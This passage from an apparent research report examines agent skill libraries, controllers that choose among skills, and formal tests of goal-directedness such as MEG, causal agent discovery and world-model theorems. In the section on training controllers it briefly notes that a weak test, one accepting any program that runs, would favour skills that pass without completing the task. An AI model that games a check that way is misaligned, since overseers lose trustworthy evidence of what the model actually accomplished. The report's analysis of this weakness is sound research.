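An agent may search for a skill, read it and then solve the task in its own way. It's easy to miss this by comparing tasks on which an agent retrieved a skill with those on which it didn't, since the two groups may differ in difficulty. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, ran each task twice, once with a skill library and once without, and looked only at the tasks for which the agent had retrieved something. Their measure is

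effect of retrieval = (failures turned into successes − successes turned into failures) / tasks with retrieval

If an agent retrieves skills on 40 tasks, and this rescues 3 of them but spoils 7, the effect is −4/40, or −10 points.

Across 17 models, retrieving a skill often lowered success, even when a model did better on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it didn't. In one set of programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate was 31.6 points higher on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on the others. But on those same tasks, its success rate was 9.1 points lower than it had been without the library. It had mostly retrieved skills for tasks it could already do. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-235B, which gained 15.5 points from retrieval on another programming benchmark.

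For two models that did especially badly, another language model examined 85 cases in which retrieval had turned a success into a failure. Most often, the answer showed no sign of the skill, which leaves the harm unexplained. A further test suggests that some of it came from interrupting the work to search and read. When Cho and Park replaced the skills with meaningless filler text, the two models still did worse than without a library, by 10.2 and 5.0 points, compared with 15.9 and 17.9 points with the real skills.

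The tasks were short programming and mathematics problems, the libraries held only eight or nine general skills, and many of the models were small or old. A strong model working for hours on an unfamiliar file format has much more to gain from instructions. The result still matters for the composition thesis, which requires a controller that can both choose skills and use them.

### Predicting a whole sequence

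SkillComposer, the small model from *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, predicts an ordered list of skills from its library of 196, whereas a search treats each skill as a separate result. It chooses one skill at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen, until it chooses a "stop" symbol. It can output only this symbol or the names of skills in the library, so it can't name a skill that doesn't exist.

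SkillComposer learned from 9,872 examples, each pairing a task with a suitable sequence of skills. All but 65 were synthetic. Language models wrote the synthetic tasks using a map of which skills produce something another skill needs, and which tend to appear together in real work. SkillComposer was trained to reproduce the example sequences, so it received no reward when the agent completed a task.

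The researchers then tested two agents on 75 SkillsBench tasks:

| Skills loaded | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| All 196 | 29.3% | 38.7% |
| The top three from a search | 44.0% | 41.8% |
| SkillComposer's sequence | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| The task's own skills | 51.1% | 48.4% |

*Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* reports large gains over having no skills, but an ordinary search achieved most of them. SkillComposer improved on the search by only 1.3 and 2.2 points. Its lists also differ from the search results in the choice and number of skills, so the comparison can't show how much the order contributed. In a separate test on 65 real tasks, a version trained only on synthetic tasks predicted exactly the right set of skills 20% of the time. That was better than the other methods that had to choose the number of skills themselves, but it still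 got the set wrong 80% of the time. Some of these errors matter little, because a capable model can often manage without one of the skills or ignore an extra one.

### When a larger library costs more than it saves

Researchers met a version of this problem long before language models. In the late 1980s, Steven Minton worked on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned from its own solutions. After solving a problem, it worked out why a certain choice had been right and stored a rule for making that choice again. Each rule was correct and could save time, but as the rules accumulated, the program could become slower than it had been with none. It had to check every rule at every decision, including the many rules that didn't apply. In *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1990), Minton defined the value of a rule as

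utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose a rule saves 10 seconds on one problem in 100, and checking it takes 0.2 seconds per problem. Its utility is 10 × 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.1 seconds per problem, so the program runs faster on average without it. PRODIGY estimated each rule's utility and discarded rules whose utility was negative. The fact that learned rules can take more time to check than they save became known as the *utility problem*.

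Progressive disclosure reduces the work of checking skills, because the model normally reads a line or two about each one instead of all the instructions. Without it, loading all 196 skills made prompts about 35% longer, and the agents gained much less than they did from three well-chosen skills (see the table above). An irrelevant skill can lead a language model to a wrong answer as well as slow it down, whereas in PRODIGY a rule that didn't apply took time to check but had no effect on the solution. In SkillsBench, tasks that came with four or more skills gained 10.1 points on average, compared with 19.0 for those with two or three, although the two groups contained different tasks.

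*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) applies the modern equivalent of Minton's remedy. The system records how often each skill succeeds and fails. It also looks for duplicates, skills with no check on their results, and skills whose output doesn't fit the next skill's input. It then merges, repairs or removes skills, or adds the missing checks and conversions. It removes a rarely useful skill only if the library has another like it.

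Song and colleagues tested the effect of growth by increasing a library from 200 to 2,000 skills. The success rate fell from 43.4% to 35.9% for an agent that searched by keywords and similarity, but only from 51.0% to 49.4% for one that used a language model to rank the skills. SkillOps stayed at about 80%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of library size. Song and colleagues had only 229 real skills, so they filled the larger libraries with damaged copies, and the share of faulty skills rose from 15% to 90%. SkillOps also received details of each task that the other agents lacked. At 200 skills, its lead over the ranking agent was about 9 points instead of 28 when all the agents had those details. The study measured whether the agent's plan for a household errand matched a reference plan, which shows only indirectly how accurately it chose skills. When the researchers gave the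 cleaned library to seven other agents, their success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points. Li likewise finds in a survey that simple search can get worse as libraries grow, but how quickly it worsens probably depends as much on near-duplicates and vague descriptions as on the number of skills.

### Whether agents reuse skills at all

A skill library is worth building only if its skills serve more than one task. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined two systems that were supposed to build reusable libraries for mathematics. LEGO-Prover stored proved statements for use in later proofs, and TroVE stored Python functions. Both had reported better results than systems without a library, but the researchers found that the two systems almost never reused what they had stored. The improvement seemed to come from correcting mistakes and from generating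 several answers and choosing the most common one.

When a smaller model ran Voyager's code, the stored skills hardly ever called one another. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reuse more directly. They gave five skill-writing methods either program code or long documents as source material, then had the same agent attempt tasks with the resulting skills. Without skills, the agent solved 13.8% of the code-based tasks and 23.4% of the document-based tasks. With generated skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on code-based tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on document-based tasks, so the skills gave little or no benefit overall.

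In some of these tests, the methods had to write a library before seeing any tasks, as a reusable library requires. These libraries generally led to worse results than those written for a known task, and sometimes to worse results than having no skills. Zhou and colleagues suggest that general instructions leave out the exact details needed for success. They had removed tasks that a strong model could solve easily and used a single mid-range model throughout, so a better agent might have got more from the same libraries.

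Agents can also use their skills often without gaining much from them. Li's survey describes a benchmark in which some agents did this while handling a series of tasks and maintaining their own skills.

The evidence of reuse is better where people or tests have selected the skills. Many SkillsBench skills existed before the tasks and still helped. In Skill∞, the most widely reused skill was the meta-skill. The agent developed it on a small set of skills and then used it to improve 83 others, which raised the final pass rate by 4.8 points compared with the original version. Tao and colleagues also had the system write one skill for three different problems in speeding up GPU programs. With it, the agent's programs ran 1.62 times as fast as the standard versions on average, compared with 1.02 times without a skill.

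### Training the controller to use its library

All of these systems except SkillComposer use a general language model as the controller, without training it for the particular library. Two other systems use reinforcement learning to train the model that chooses and applies the skills.

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) describes SAGE, which stores skills as Python functions. During training, the agent works through a chain of similar tasks and can reuse functions it wrote for earlier ones. It is rewarded for completing the tasks, with an extra reward for creating and using skills. This gives the agent an incentive to write functions that will be useful later. The systems that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined lacked this incentive.

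*SkillRL* (2026) stores skills as short written lessons. A language model extracts them from successful and failed attempts and divides them into general advice and advice for one type of task. The agent retrieves relevant lessons as it trains, and the system adds new ones when the agent keeps failing at something. The library and the controller therefore develop together, as they do in option-critic. Since training also changes the model's weights, they may come to encode some of the written advice.

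This kind of training uses one measure of success to shape both the skills and the choice among them. The trained controller need not pursue that measure as its own goal, since it may only have learned which function to use for each kind of request. But the measure limits what the controller can learn, and Li's survey finds that the quality of the test makes a substantial difference. AutoGPT's test accepted any program that ran without an error. Training with a test like that would favour skills that run, whether or not they complete the task.

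## Selecting skills without looking ahead

A controller could select skills by fixed rules, without considering where they lead. Each skill would start when the system senses a certain cue, and built-in connections would determine which skill gives way when two could run at once. The relocation reply rests on the assumption that something has to choose among skills by considering their outcomes. If fixed rules could produce broad competence, that assumption would be false, and composing skills would not move an objective into the controller.

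### Brooks's layered robot

In most mobile robots of the 1980s, one part built a model of the surroundings, the next used it to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the roboticist Rodney Brooks instead divided a robot's control system by behaviour. In this *subsumption architecture*, each layer adds a new ability, and the lower layers still work if the upper ones fail.

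Layer 0 keeps the robot from hitting things. One module maps nearby obstacles from the sonar readings. Another treats each obstacle as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, a third module turns the robot and drives it away. A fourth sends a stop signal whenever something is dead ahead, whether or not the robot is moving. With this layer alone, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway.

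Layer 1 makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, a module picks a new heading, and a second module adjusts it to avoid obstacles. The adjusted heading *suppresses* layer 0's driving commands, replacing them for a fixed time. Layer 0 keeps running, so its commands get through again when layer 1 sends nothing.

Layer 2 makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module blocks the wandering and starts a search for a long stretch of free space. Another module then sends headings to layer 1 until the robot has travelled about the right distance. When people stepped in front of the robot, it went around them and continued to the same place.

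Because of faulty sonar readings, the robot's destination was sometimes behind a wall. The pull toward the destination and the push away from the wall then nearly cancelled out, and the robot stopped. No module detected that the trip had failed, but the robot was idle, so layer 2 started a new search. A delivery robot with a rule to leave any tap where the cup stays empty could handle a dry tap in the same way. But like a controller with a fixed list, it would still try the dry tap first.

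Like a standing objective, the wiring settles conflicts between behaviours consistently, but it does so without comparing outcomes. The robot would steer around an empty cardboard box even if the trip were urgent and hitting the box would do no harm. Layer 2 comes closer to pursuing a goal. One of its modules receives a destination from another and keeps correcting the robot's course towards it, so the destination serves as the goal for that trip.

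Brooks listed eight levels of competence, the last two of which involve making and revising plans. The 1986 robot had the first two levels and part of the third. Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm started to reach when its wheels stopped turning, so no other module had to signal the arm that a can was in front of it. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes Herbert as unreliable and argues that the approach had reached the limit of what it could do. Upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so designers couldn't work on the layers independently.

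Game developers later adopted a tidier fixed rule, the *behaviour tree*. A signal repeatedly passes down from the root. At a "priority" node, the tree tries the branches in order until one succeeds or is still running. At a "sequence" node, it runs them in order until one fails. Designers can change a branch without rewriting the others, which fixes much of the trouble with layers. But Pereira and Engel (2015) point out in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents* that the tree depends entirely on an expert's work and can't adapt when the environment changes. They propose adding reinforcement learning at chosen nodes, which would bring reward back into the controller.

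### Maes's competing modules

In Brooks's robot, the wiring determines in advance which behaviour wins. Pattie Maes, also at MIT, designed a network in which the winner depends on the situation and the agent's goals. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) calls the skills "competence modules". Each module lists the conditions it needs, the facts it should make true and the facts it should make false. For example, picking up a board requires a board within reach and an empty hand, and should leave the board in the hand.

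Each module also has an activation level, a number that changes from moment to moment. Maes (1991), in *Adaptive Action Selection*, explains how it changes:

- The current situation activates modules whose conditions it meets.
- Each goal activates modules that would achieve it, in proportion to the goal's strength.
- A module that can't run yet passes activation back to modules that could supply its missing conditions. A module that can run passes activation forward to modules it would make possible.
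- Modules weaken others that would undo their conditions, and goals already achieved weaken modules that would undo them.

A module runs if all its conditions hold, its activation is above a threshold and no other module that qualifies has more.

In Maes's example, an agent has the goal of sanding a board, with strength 40, and the goal of spray-painting itself, with strength 90. Suppose that a board and a sprayer are both within reach of its one hand. To keep the arithmetic short, let the situation add 20 to each pick-up module per round, let a module that can't run pass back half its activation, and ignore everything else. After two rounds, the totals are:

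| Module | From the situation | Passed back | Total | Total if the strengths are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up board | 40 | 20 | 60 | 85 |
| Pick up sprayer | 40 | 45 | 85 | 60 |

If the threshold is 50, the agent picks up the sprayer. If the strengths are swapped, it picks up the board instead, although the modules and their connections are the same.

Maes's network therefore shows that a system can select skills without a central controller, but the network still relies on goals, which enter as inputs, and on lists of expected effects, which act as a simple world model. It also looks ahead, because activation spreads backward from a goal through the steps that lead to it. A higher threshold gives activation more time to spread, so the agent acts more slowly but takes longer chains of action into account.

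The network has five such settings, and Maes found that choosing them by hand could be very difficult. A second network of the same kind solved this by monitoring the first and adjusting its settings to meet preset performance goals. Modules also have no variables to pass to each other, as *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* notes. The module for picking up a board therefore can't signal to the sanding module which of two boards is in the hand. An assistant that must bring the blue cup and leave the red one needs some way to pass on such details.

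### Routine action in people

*Attention to Action* (1986), by the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, describes a similar competition in people. In their theory, a person has a *schema*, or stored procedure, for each familiar action. Seeing a kettle activates the schema for filling it, and active schemas inhibit one another until one is selected. This process, which they called *contention scheduling*, lets someone make breakfast while thinking about something else.

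A second mechanism, the *supervisory attentional system*, operates when a task is new or dangerous, when something goes wrong, or when a person has to resist a strong habit. It controls actions indirectly, by strengthening some schemas and weakening others. This division between scheduling and supervision explains familiar slips, such as going upstairs to change for dinner and getting into bed instead. It also fits the behaviour of some people with frontal lobe damage, who pick up and use objects in front of them for no apparent reason, as though scheduling continued without supervision.

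Norman and Shallice's theory makes it plausible that people do many routine things without considering outcomes. But the unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones that matter for the composition thesis, are assigned to the supervisory system, and Norman and Shallice explained much less about how that system works.

Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut questioned whether routine action needs separate schemas. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), they trained one neural network to make coffee and tea in a simulation. At each step, the network received information about the object it was looking at and the one it was holding, and produced the next action. Its internal activity fed back into the next step, so it could keep track of what it had done. The network had no unit for "make coffee" with a unit for "add sugar" beneath it.

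Adding sugar looks the same in coffee-making and tea-making, but the right next step differs. The network learned to keep slightly different patterns of activity while adding sugar in each task. When Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to this activity, the network made humanlike slips, such as putting cream in tea. It slipped from tea-making into coffee-making more often if it had practised making coffee more. More noise produced disorganized behaviour like that of some patients with brain damage.

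The coffee network shows that behaviour can have parts and subparts even if the system producing it has no matching hierarchy. But the network learned by reproducing correct sequences, so someone had already worked out how to make the drinks. Richard Cooper and Shallice argued in 2006 that the flexibility of ordinary action requires explicit goals and schemas. Botvinick and Plaut replied that Cooper and Shallice had underestimated what such networks can do. The coffee network offers little evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because it was a model of routine ones.

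### The wasp at its burrow

A digger wasp seems to follow fixed rules. Before she drags a paralysed cricket into her burrow, she leaves it at the entrance and goes in, apparently to inspect the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. According to the popular story, she will do this indefinitely, and one wasp did it 40 times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's scientific name *Sphex*, for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over about 30 years.

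*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported the 40 repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, where one wasp, after two or three repetitions, took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours soon did the same. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested a related wasp on three days, and each time she changed her behaviour after a few repetitions. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 retelling became the standard version, left out the Peckhams' result, although his likely source gave it immediately after Fabre's.

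The most systematic test described in Keijzer's history is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, and ten broke the pattern by dragging the prey in from a new position. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four stopped for other reasons. Brockmann suggested that repositioning the prey is useful because it can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner found that some wasps go inside to turn around.

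These results undermine the story as proof that the wasps' behaviour is completely rigid, but they don't show that the wasps plan. A wasp might stop repeating herself because each failed visit weakens the tendency to go in. A robot could do the same with a counter. Fixed rules can produce behaviour that changes with experience if they respond to the animal's internal state as well as to what it senses.

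Other parts of the wasps' lives require more than a chain of reflexes. In the species that Gerard Baerends studied around 1940, a wasp looks after several nests at once. After inspecting a nest once, she adjusts how much food she brings there for the rest of that day and the next. *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, from Neuroscience News, describes more recent research which found that digger wasps can keep track of up to nine burrows with an error rate of 1.5%. The wasp is therefore a poor example of an animal without memory, though it may still be an example of one that doesn't predict the results of its actions.

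### Kirsh's objection

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) asked how far such rules could go. He agreed with Brooks that a great deal of intelligent behaviour needs no reasoning. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, only has to find a piece that fits. They don't need to look ahead, because a correct move never prevents a later correct move. Rules that respond to local cues can work wherever the cues are visible and mistakes can be undone.

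Making tea for guests meets these conditions only in part. Local cues are enough for pouring and stirring, but the person must also prepare enough water, cups and biscuits for everyone, and nothing in the kitchen shows how many guests are waiting. They must also arrange the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour. The delivery robot has the same problem, since nothing at the tap shows that the storeroom is dark.

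Kirsh also argues that a robot with many desires needs to represent and weigh them to settle conflicts between them. A simpler method is to act on the strongest current want. At an open refrigerator, a hungry robot would eat until its hunger had fallen far enough, then drink. But a person might turn down an unappetizing breakfast in exchange for a voucher for a five-course lunch, since taste, comfort and diet may all be reasons to wait despite hunger. A fixed ranking of wants can't easily handle such cases.

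Kirsh defends the use of concepts, not a single overall objective. A robot could weigh taste against hunger for one meal and use different weights for the next. His argument therefore supports the relocation reply's claim that a capable controller has to consider outcomes, but it doesn't show that the controller needs a standing objective.

Brooks thought that AI research should have started with sensing and movement rather than reasoning. In *Intelligence without reason* (1991), he argues that traditional AI began with thought and reason, which people know only through introspection, and so left out large parts of intelligence. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he infers that moving and sensing are the harder problem, because evolution took far longer to produce animals that did both well than to get from those animals to human reasoning. A robot can also look at the world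 again instead of maintaining a model that may be wrong. Brooks acknowledged that nobody knew how many layers a robot could have, or how complex its behaviour could become without central representations, and expected experiments to answer both questions.

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots contain about as much representation as traditional systems but differ in lacking central control. On this reading, Brooks could accept some of what Kirsh asks for, as long as no single part collects all the information and decides. Maes's network is such a system, with explicit goals and expected effects but no central part that chooses what to do.

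The experiments that followed supported Brooks on moving safely through a changing environment, but they didn't show that adding more layers would eventually lead to tasks like serving tea. According to *Modularity and specialized learning*, robots and other agents built from separate behaviours stopped becoming more complex well before they reached the intelligence of animals.

### Does a controller explain anything?

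If a robot's competence comes from a controller that always picks the right skill, the controller's own competence needs explaining too. Saying that it contains a smaller controller with good judgement only repeats the problem. Philosophers call this the *homunculus regress*, after the imaginary little man in the head who interprets the senses and decides what to do. Norman and Shallice's supervisory system is open to this objection, and Maes's second network would be too if it needed a third to adjust it.

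In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett replies that such explanations go wrong only if the inner agent has all the abilities it is supposed to explain. A clever controller can be made of less clever parts, each made of still simpler ones. The regress ends with parts whose jobs are so simple, such as answering yes or no, that a machine can obviously do them.

For example, the controller that chooses actions using successor features only multiplies, adds and compares numbers. None of these operations is itself directed at a cup or a lamp, yet the robot as a whole goes after whichever of them is rewarded in the task.

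So a controller can pursue goals even if none of its parts do, which removes one objection to the relocation reply. Showing that every part is simple and has no goals therefore doesn't support the composition thesis, since a planner can also be built from simple parts without goals, such as adders and comparators.

Dennett gives another example that complicates the relocation reply. A programmer once said of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the program's moves, but no line of its code contained such an instruction. The tendency came from many parts working together. Likewise, an objective could belong to a whole system without being stored in its controller, so finding no goal in the controller's code wouldn't show that the system lacks one.

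### Rules fitted in advance

All these systems respond well because something matched their rules to their tasks beforehand. Brooks's team tested each layer in the laboratory before adding the next. Evolution favoured wasps whose routines kept their young alive. People learn to make coffee by making it many times, and Botvinick and Plaut's network learned from finished examples. *Modularity and specialized learning* attributes much of the early success of behaviour-based systems to knowledge that engineers built in.

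Kirsh makes this point about recovering from failure. The same failure can need different remedies. A robot might drop a cup because its gripper is wet, the cup is too heavy or somebody bumps into the robot. A designer could store a response to every case, but would have to reason about the cases first and would then have "compiled his answer" into the machine, as Kirsh puts it. The number of cases also doubles with each cue that can be present or absent, so 20 cues give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A few rules can cover them all if each cue calls for the same response regardless of the others, but not if the right response depends on the combination.

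Fixed rules can still work in situations nobody foresaw. Brooks's robot could go around a person it had never encountered because it treated a new person like any other obstacle. The storeroom errand is harder because each skill's usual cue appears at some point, but no cue indicates that the lamp should come before the water. Training on a wide range of tasks could fit rules to many more situations, perhaps including rules for switching between specialists. However, one theorem implies that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. If design, evolution or earlier practice hasn't covered an errand, the controller has to work out the order of the skills when the request arrives.

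## How to tell whether a controller is goal-directed

A controller that follows a fixed list could run the same skills in the same order as one that chooses skills for their outcomes, so we can't tell which kind a robot has just by watching it complete an errand. Three tests can help, although they sometimes give conflicting results for the same component.

### Whether a goal helps to predict behaviour

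In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can calculate from its physics, assume its parts will work as designed, or treat it as having beliefs and goals and work out what it would rationally do given them. Dennett called the third way the *intentional stance*. In his view, a system has goals if this stance predicts its behaviour well, whatever is inside it.

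Suppose someone blocks the corridor that the delivery robot normally uses. If we assume the robot's goal is to bring water to the storeroom, we can predict, without knowing anything about its motors or code, that it will take another route. By contrast, assuming that a timer wants light doesn't help us predict that it will switch on a lamp at six.

The goal also has to predict the controller's behaviour better than a description of its mechanism does. Otherwise anything would count as goal-directed, because one can always invent a goal that only restates the behaviour, as with the toolbox.

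A weakness of Dennett's test is that its result depends on what the observer knows. An engineer who can read a thermostat's circuit has little need to describe the thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees. For someone who sees only the temperature, that may be the best description available.

### Scoring the prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). They start with a candidate goal, written as a score for each outcome. For every level of success at that goal, they find the policy that reaches this level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. These policies are the predictions one could make from knowing only the goal and how good the system is at achieving it. MEG measures how much better the best of them predicts the system's choices than a random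 guess does:

MEG = max over π′ of E[ sum over decisions of ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the policies just described, d is the option the system chose, s is what it observed, and k is the number of options it had. E is the average over the situations the system meets and the choices it makes.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average logarithm is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

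| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. This is odd but makes some sense, because always missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random.

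A controller gets a low score for goal-directedness when its goal is easy to achieve. In a small grid-world experiment, enlarging the target area lowered the score of the policy that was best at reaching it, because more of the possible behaviours would have done well. A robot that completes only easy errands therefore gives little evidence that it is pursuing them.

The score also depends heavily on which goal the researcher tests. A system may score low only because nobody tested the goal it pursues, but any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the "goal" can be the actions themselves. MEG also can't separate means from ends. If a robot can affect someone's thirst only by delivering water, it scores at least as high for controlling the delivery as for controlling the thirst.

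### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that counts a system as an agent if it would have acted differently had its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse on ice slips the opposite way on a quarter of its moves, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Heading left now succeeds 70% of the time. The mouse will switch to heading left if it was heading right to get the cheese, but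 will keep heading right if it was acting out of habit.

This test can separate means from ends. If the experimenter delivers the cheese regardless of where the mouse stands, a mouse that cared about its position only as a way to get cheese will stop adjusting to the ice.

The system must have some way to get information about the change, so whether it passes the test can depend on how much of its history we include. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is fixed and fails the test, but the training process passes because it would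 have produced a different policy in a different environment.

The test requires changing the effects of the system's actions, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents, but the proof assumes that each agent always makes the best available choice. MacDermott and colleagues object that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that the researcher has to decide by hand which variables describe events and which describe how those events come about.

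### Three parts of a code-writing agent

The following verdicts on an agent like Voyager are this report's own analysis. They come from the definitions and Voyager's published design, so an experiment could overturn them.

The first example is the stored program that catches five fish. Anyone who can read the code can predict every step, including the mistakes, so the intentional stance adds little. MEG gives the program a high score for catching fish. If it makes four two-way choices and only one sequence leads to fish, it scores 4 × 0.69 = 2.77, the highest possible. The program alone fails the causal test, because it would go on fishing even if a game update meant that fishing rods caught only old boots. It passes only if we include the process that created it, because the verifier would then have rejected the program and GPT-4 would have written another.

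Voyager's similarity search returns the five skills whose descriptions best match the task. Assuming its goal is to find useful skills predicts its results fairly well, but comparing the embeddings predicts them exactly. Suppose the library has 100 skills, one of which is right for each task. Five skills drawn at random would include the right one 5% of the time, and Voyager's search included it 96.5% of the time. For the goal of including the right skill, the search's MEG score is 0.965 × log(0.965/0.05) + 0.035 × log(0.035/0.95) = 2.74, out of a possible 3.00. Yet the search fails the causal test, because if the best-matching program stopped working, its description would be the same and the search would still return it.

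The model that picks the next task is the hardest to judge. Nobody can predict its choices by reading billions of weights, so the intentional stance is useful. If we assume that the model seeks new items within the player's reach, we will expect stone tools after wooden ones. We would expect the same if it repeated the order in which people usually play, so MEG for finding new items would be high either way.

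The causal test could distinguish a model that chooses tasks for their results from one that follows the usual order. A researcher could change the game so that iron ore disappears when mined, and state this in the prompt. The first model should stop proposing to mine iron, while the second would continue. A model's weights are fixed, like those of any trained policy, but it can still adapt because the prompt describes the change.

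| Part | Does a goal predict better than the mechanism? | MEG | Does it adapt when its effects change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing program | No, for someone who can read the code | High for catching fish | No, unless we include how it was written |
| Similarity search | No | High for including the right skill | No, unless we include the engineers who chose it |
| Task picker | Probably | High for finding new items | Unknown without an experiment |

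MEG is high for all three parts because someone or something had already fitted each one to its job. The causal test is closest to the meaning of "goal-directed" used here, which is that a choice changes when its consequences change. By that standard, a stored skill can be very good at its job without being goal-directed, and the part worth testing is the one that picks tasks.

### What a system must know to handle long tasks

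A world model lets a controller adapt before it fails. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any system able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have one, which contradicts Brooks's view that a robot can do without one.

The theorem is about *goal-conditioned policies*, which take a goal and everything that has happened so far and output an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a cup, then filling it, then reaching the storeroom. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n, so the example has depth 3. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

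The system may fall short of the best possible policy, within a limit set by its *failure rate*, d. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would complete an errand 90% of the time, a robot with d = 0.2 must complete it at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

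√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For an action that works half the time, so that P = 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate d | Goal depth n | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 401 | 0.11 |

If the true probability is 0.5, an error of 0.40 means the estimate could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90, so competence at goals of depth 5 proves very little about the system's model. At depth 51 the model must be much more accurate. Even a system that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But its model can still be inaccurate about rare events. If a door jams one time in 100, the error bound at depth 51 with d = 0.2 is 0.022, more than twice the probability of a jam.

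### How either-or goals reveal the model

The proof works by offering the system bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of a robot's attempts, and we want to know whether the robot's policy reflects that rate. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then open the door at most r times in ten attempts, or it can turn right first and then open the door more than r times in ten attempts. Its first turn shows which outcome it is betting on.

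When r is 6, the probability of more than six successes is 0.65, so the best choice is to turn right. When r is 7, the probability of at most seven successes is 0.62, so the best choice is to turn left. Because the robot switches between 6 and 7, we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. More attempts give a finer estimate, which is why deeper goals reveal more. If the robot sometimes makes the wrong bet, the switching point becomes less precise, and the higher the failure rate, the less precise it can be.

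Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't hold for systems whose goals concern only the next step. To open a door in its next step, a robot only has to rank pulling above pushing, whether pulling works 60% or 99% of the time. We therefore can't recover anything about these probabilities from the behaviour of a system that is competent only at such goals.

The experiment tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the recovered model's accuracy. Still, the model's average error was low, and it fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. The theorem's assumptions may therefore be stronger than necessary, at least in small environments.

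### Randomness and hidden information

The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but gives a weaker bound. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the error bound at depth 51 rises from 0.11 to about 0.21. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing.

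Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomize. The original bets contain many more alternatives, because each possible order of successes and failures counts as a separate one. The result therefore applies to agents that are competent at far fewer goals.

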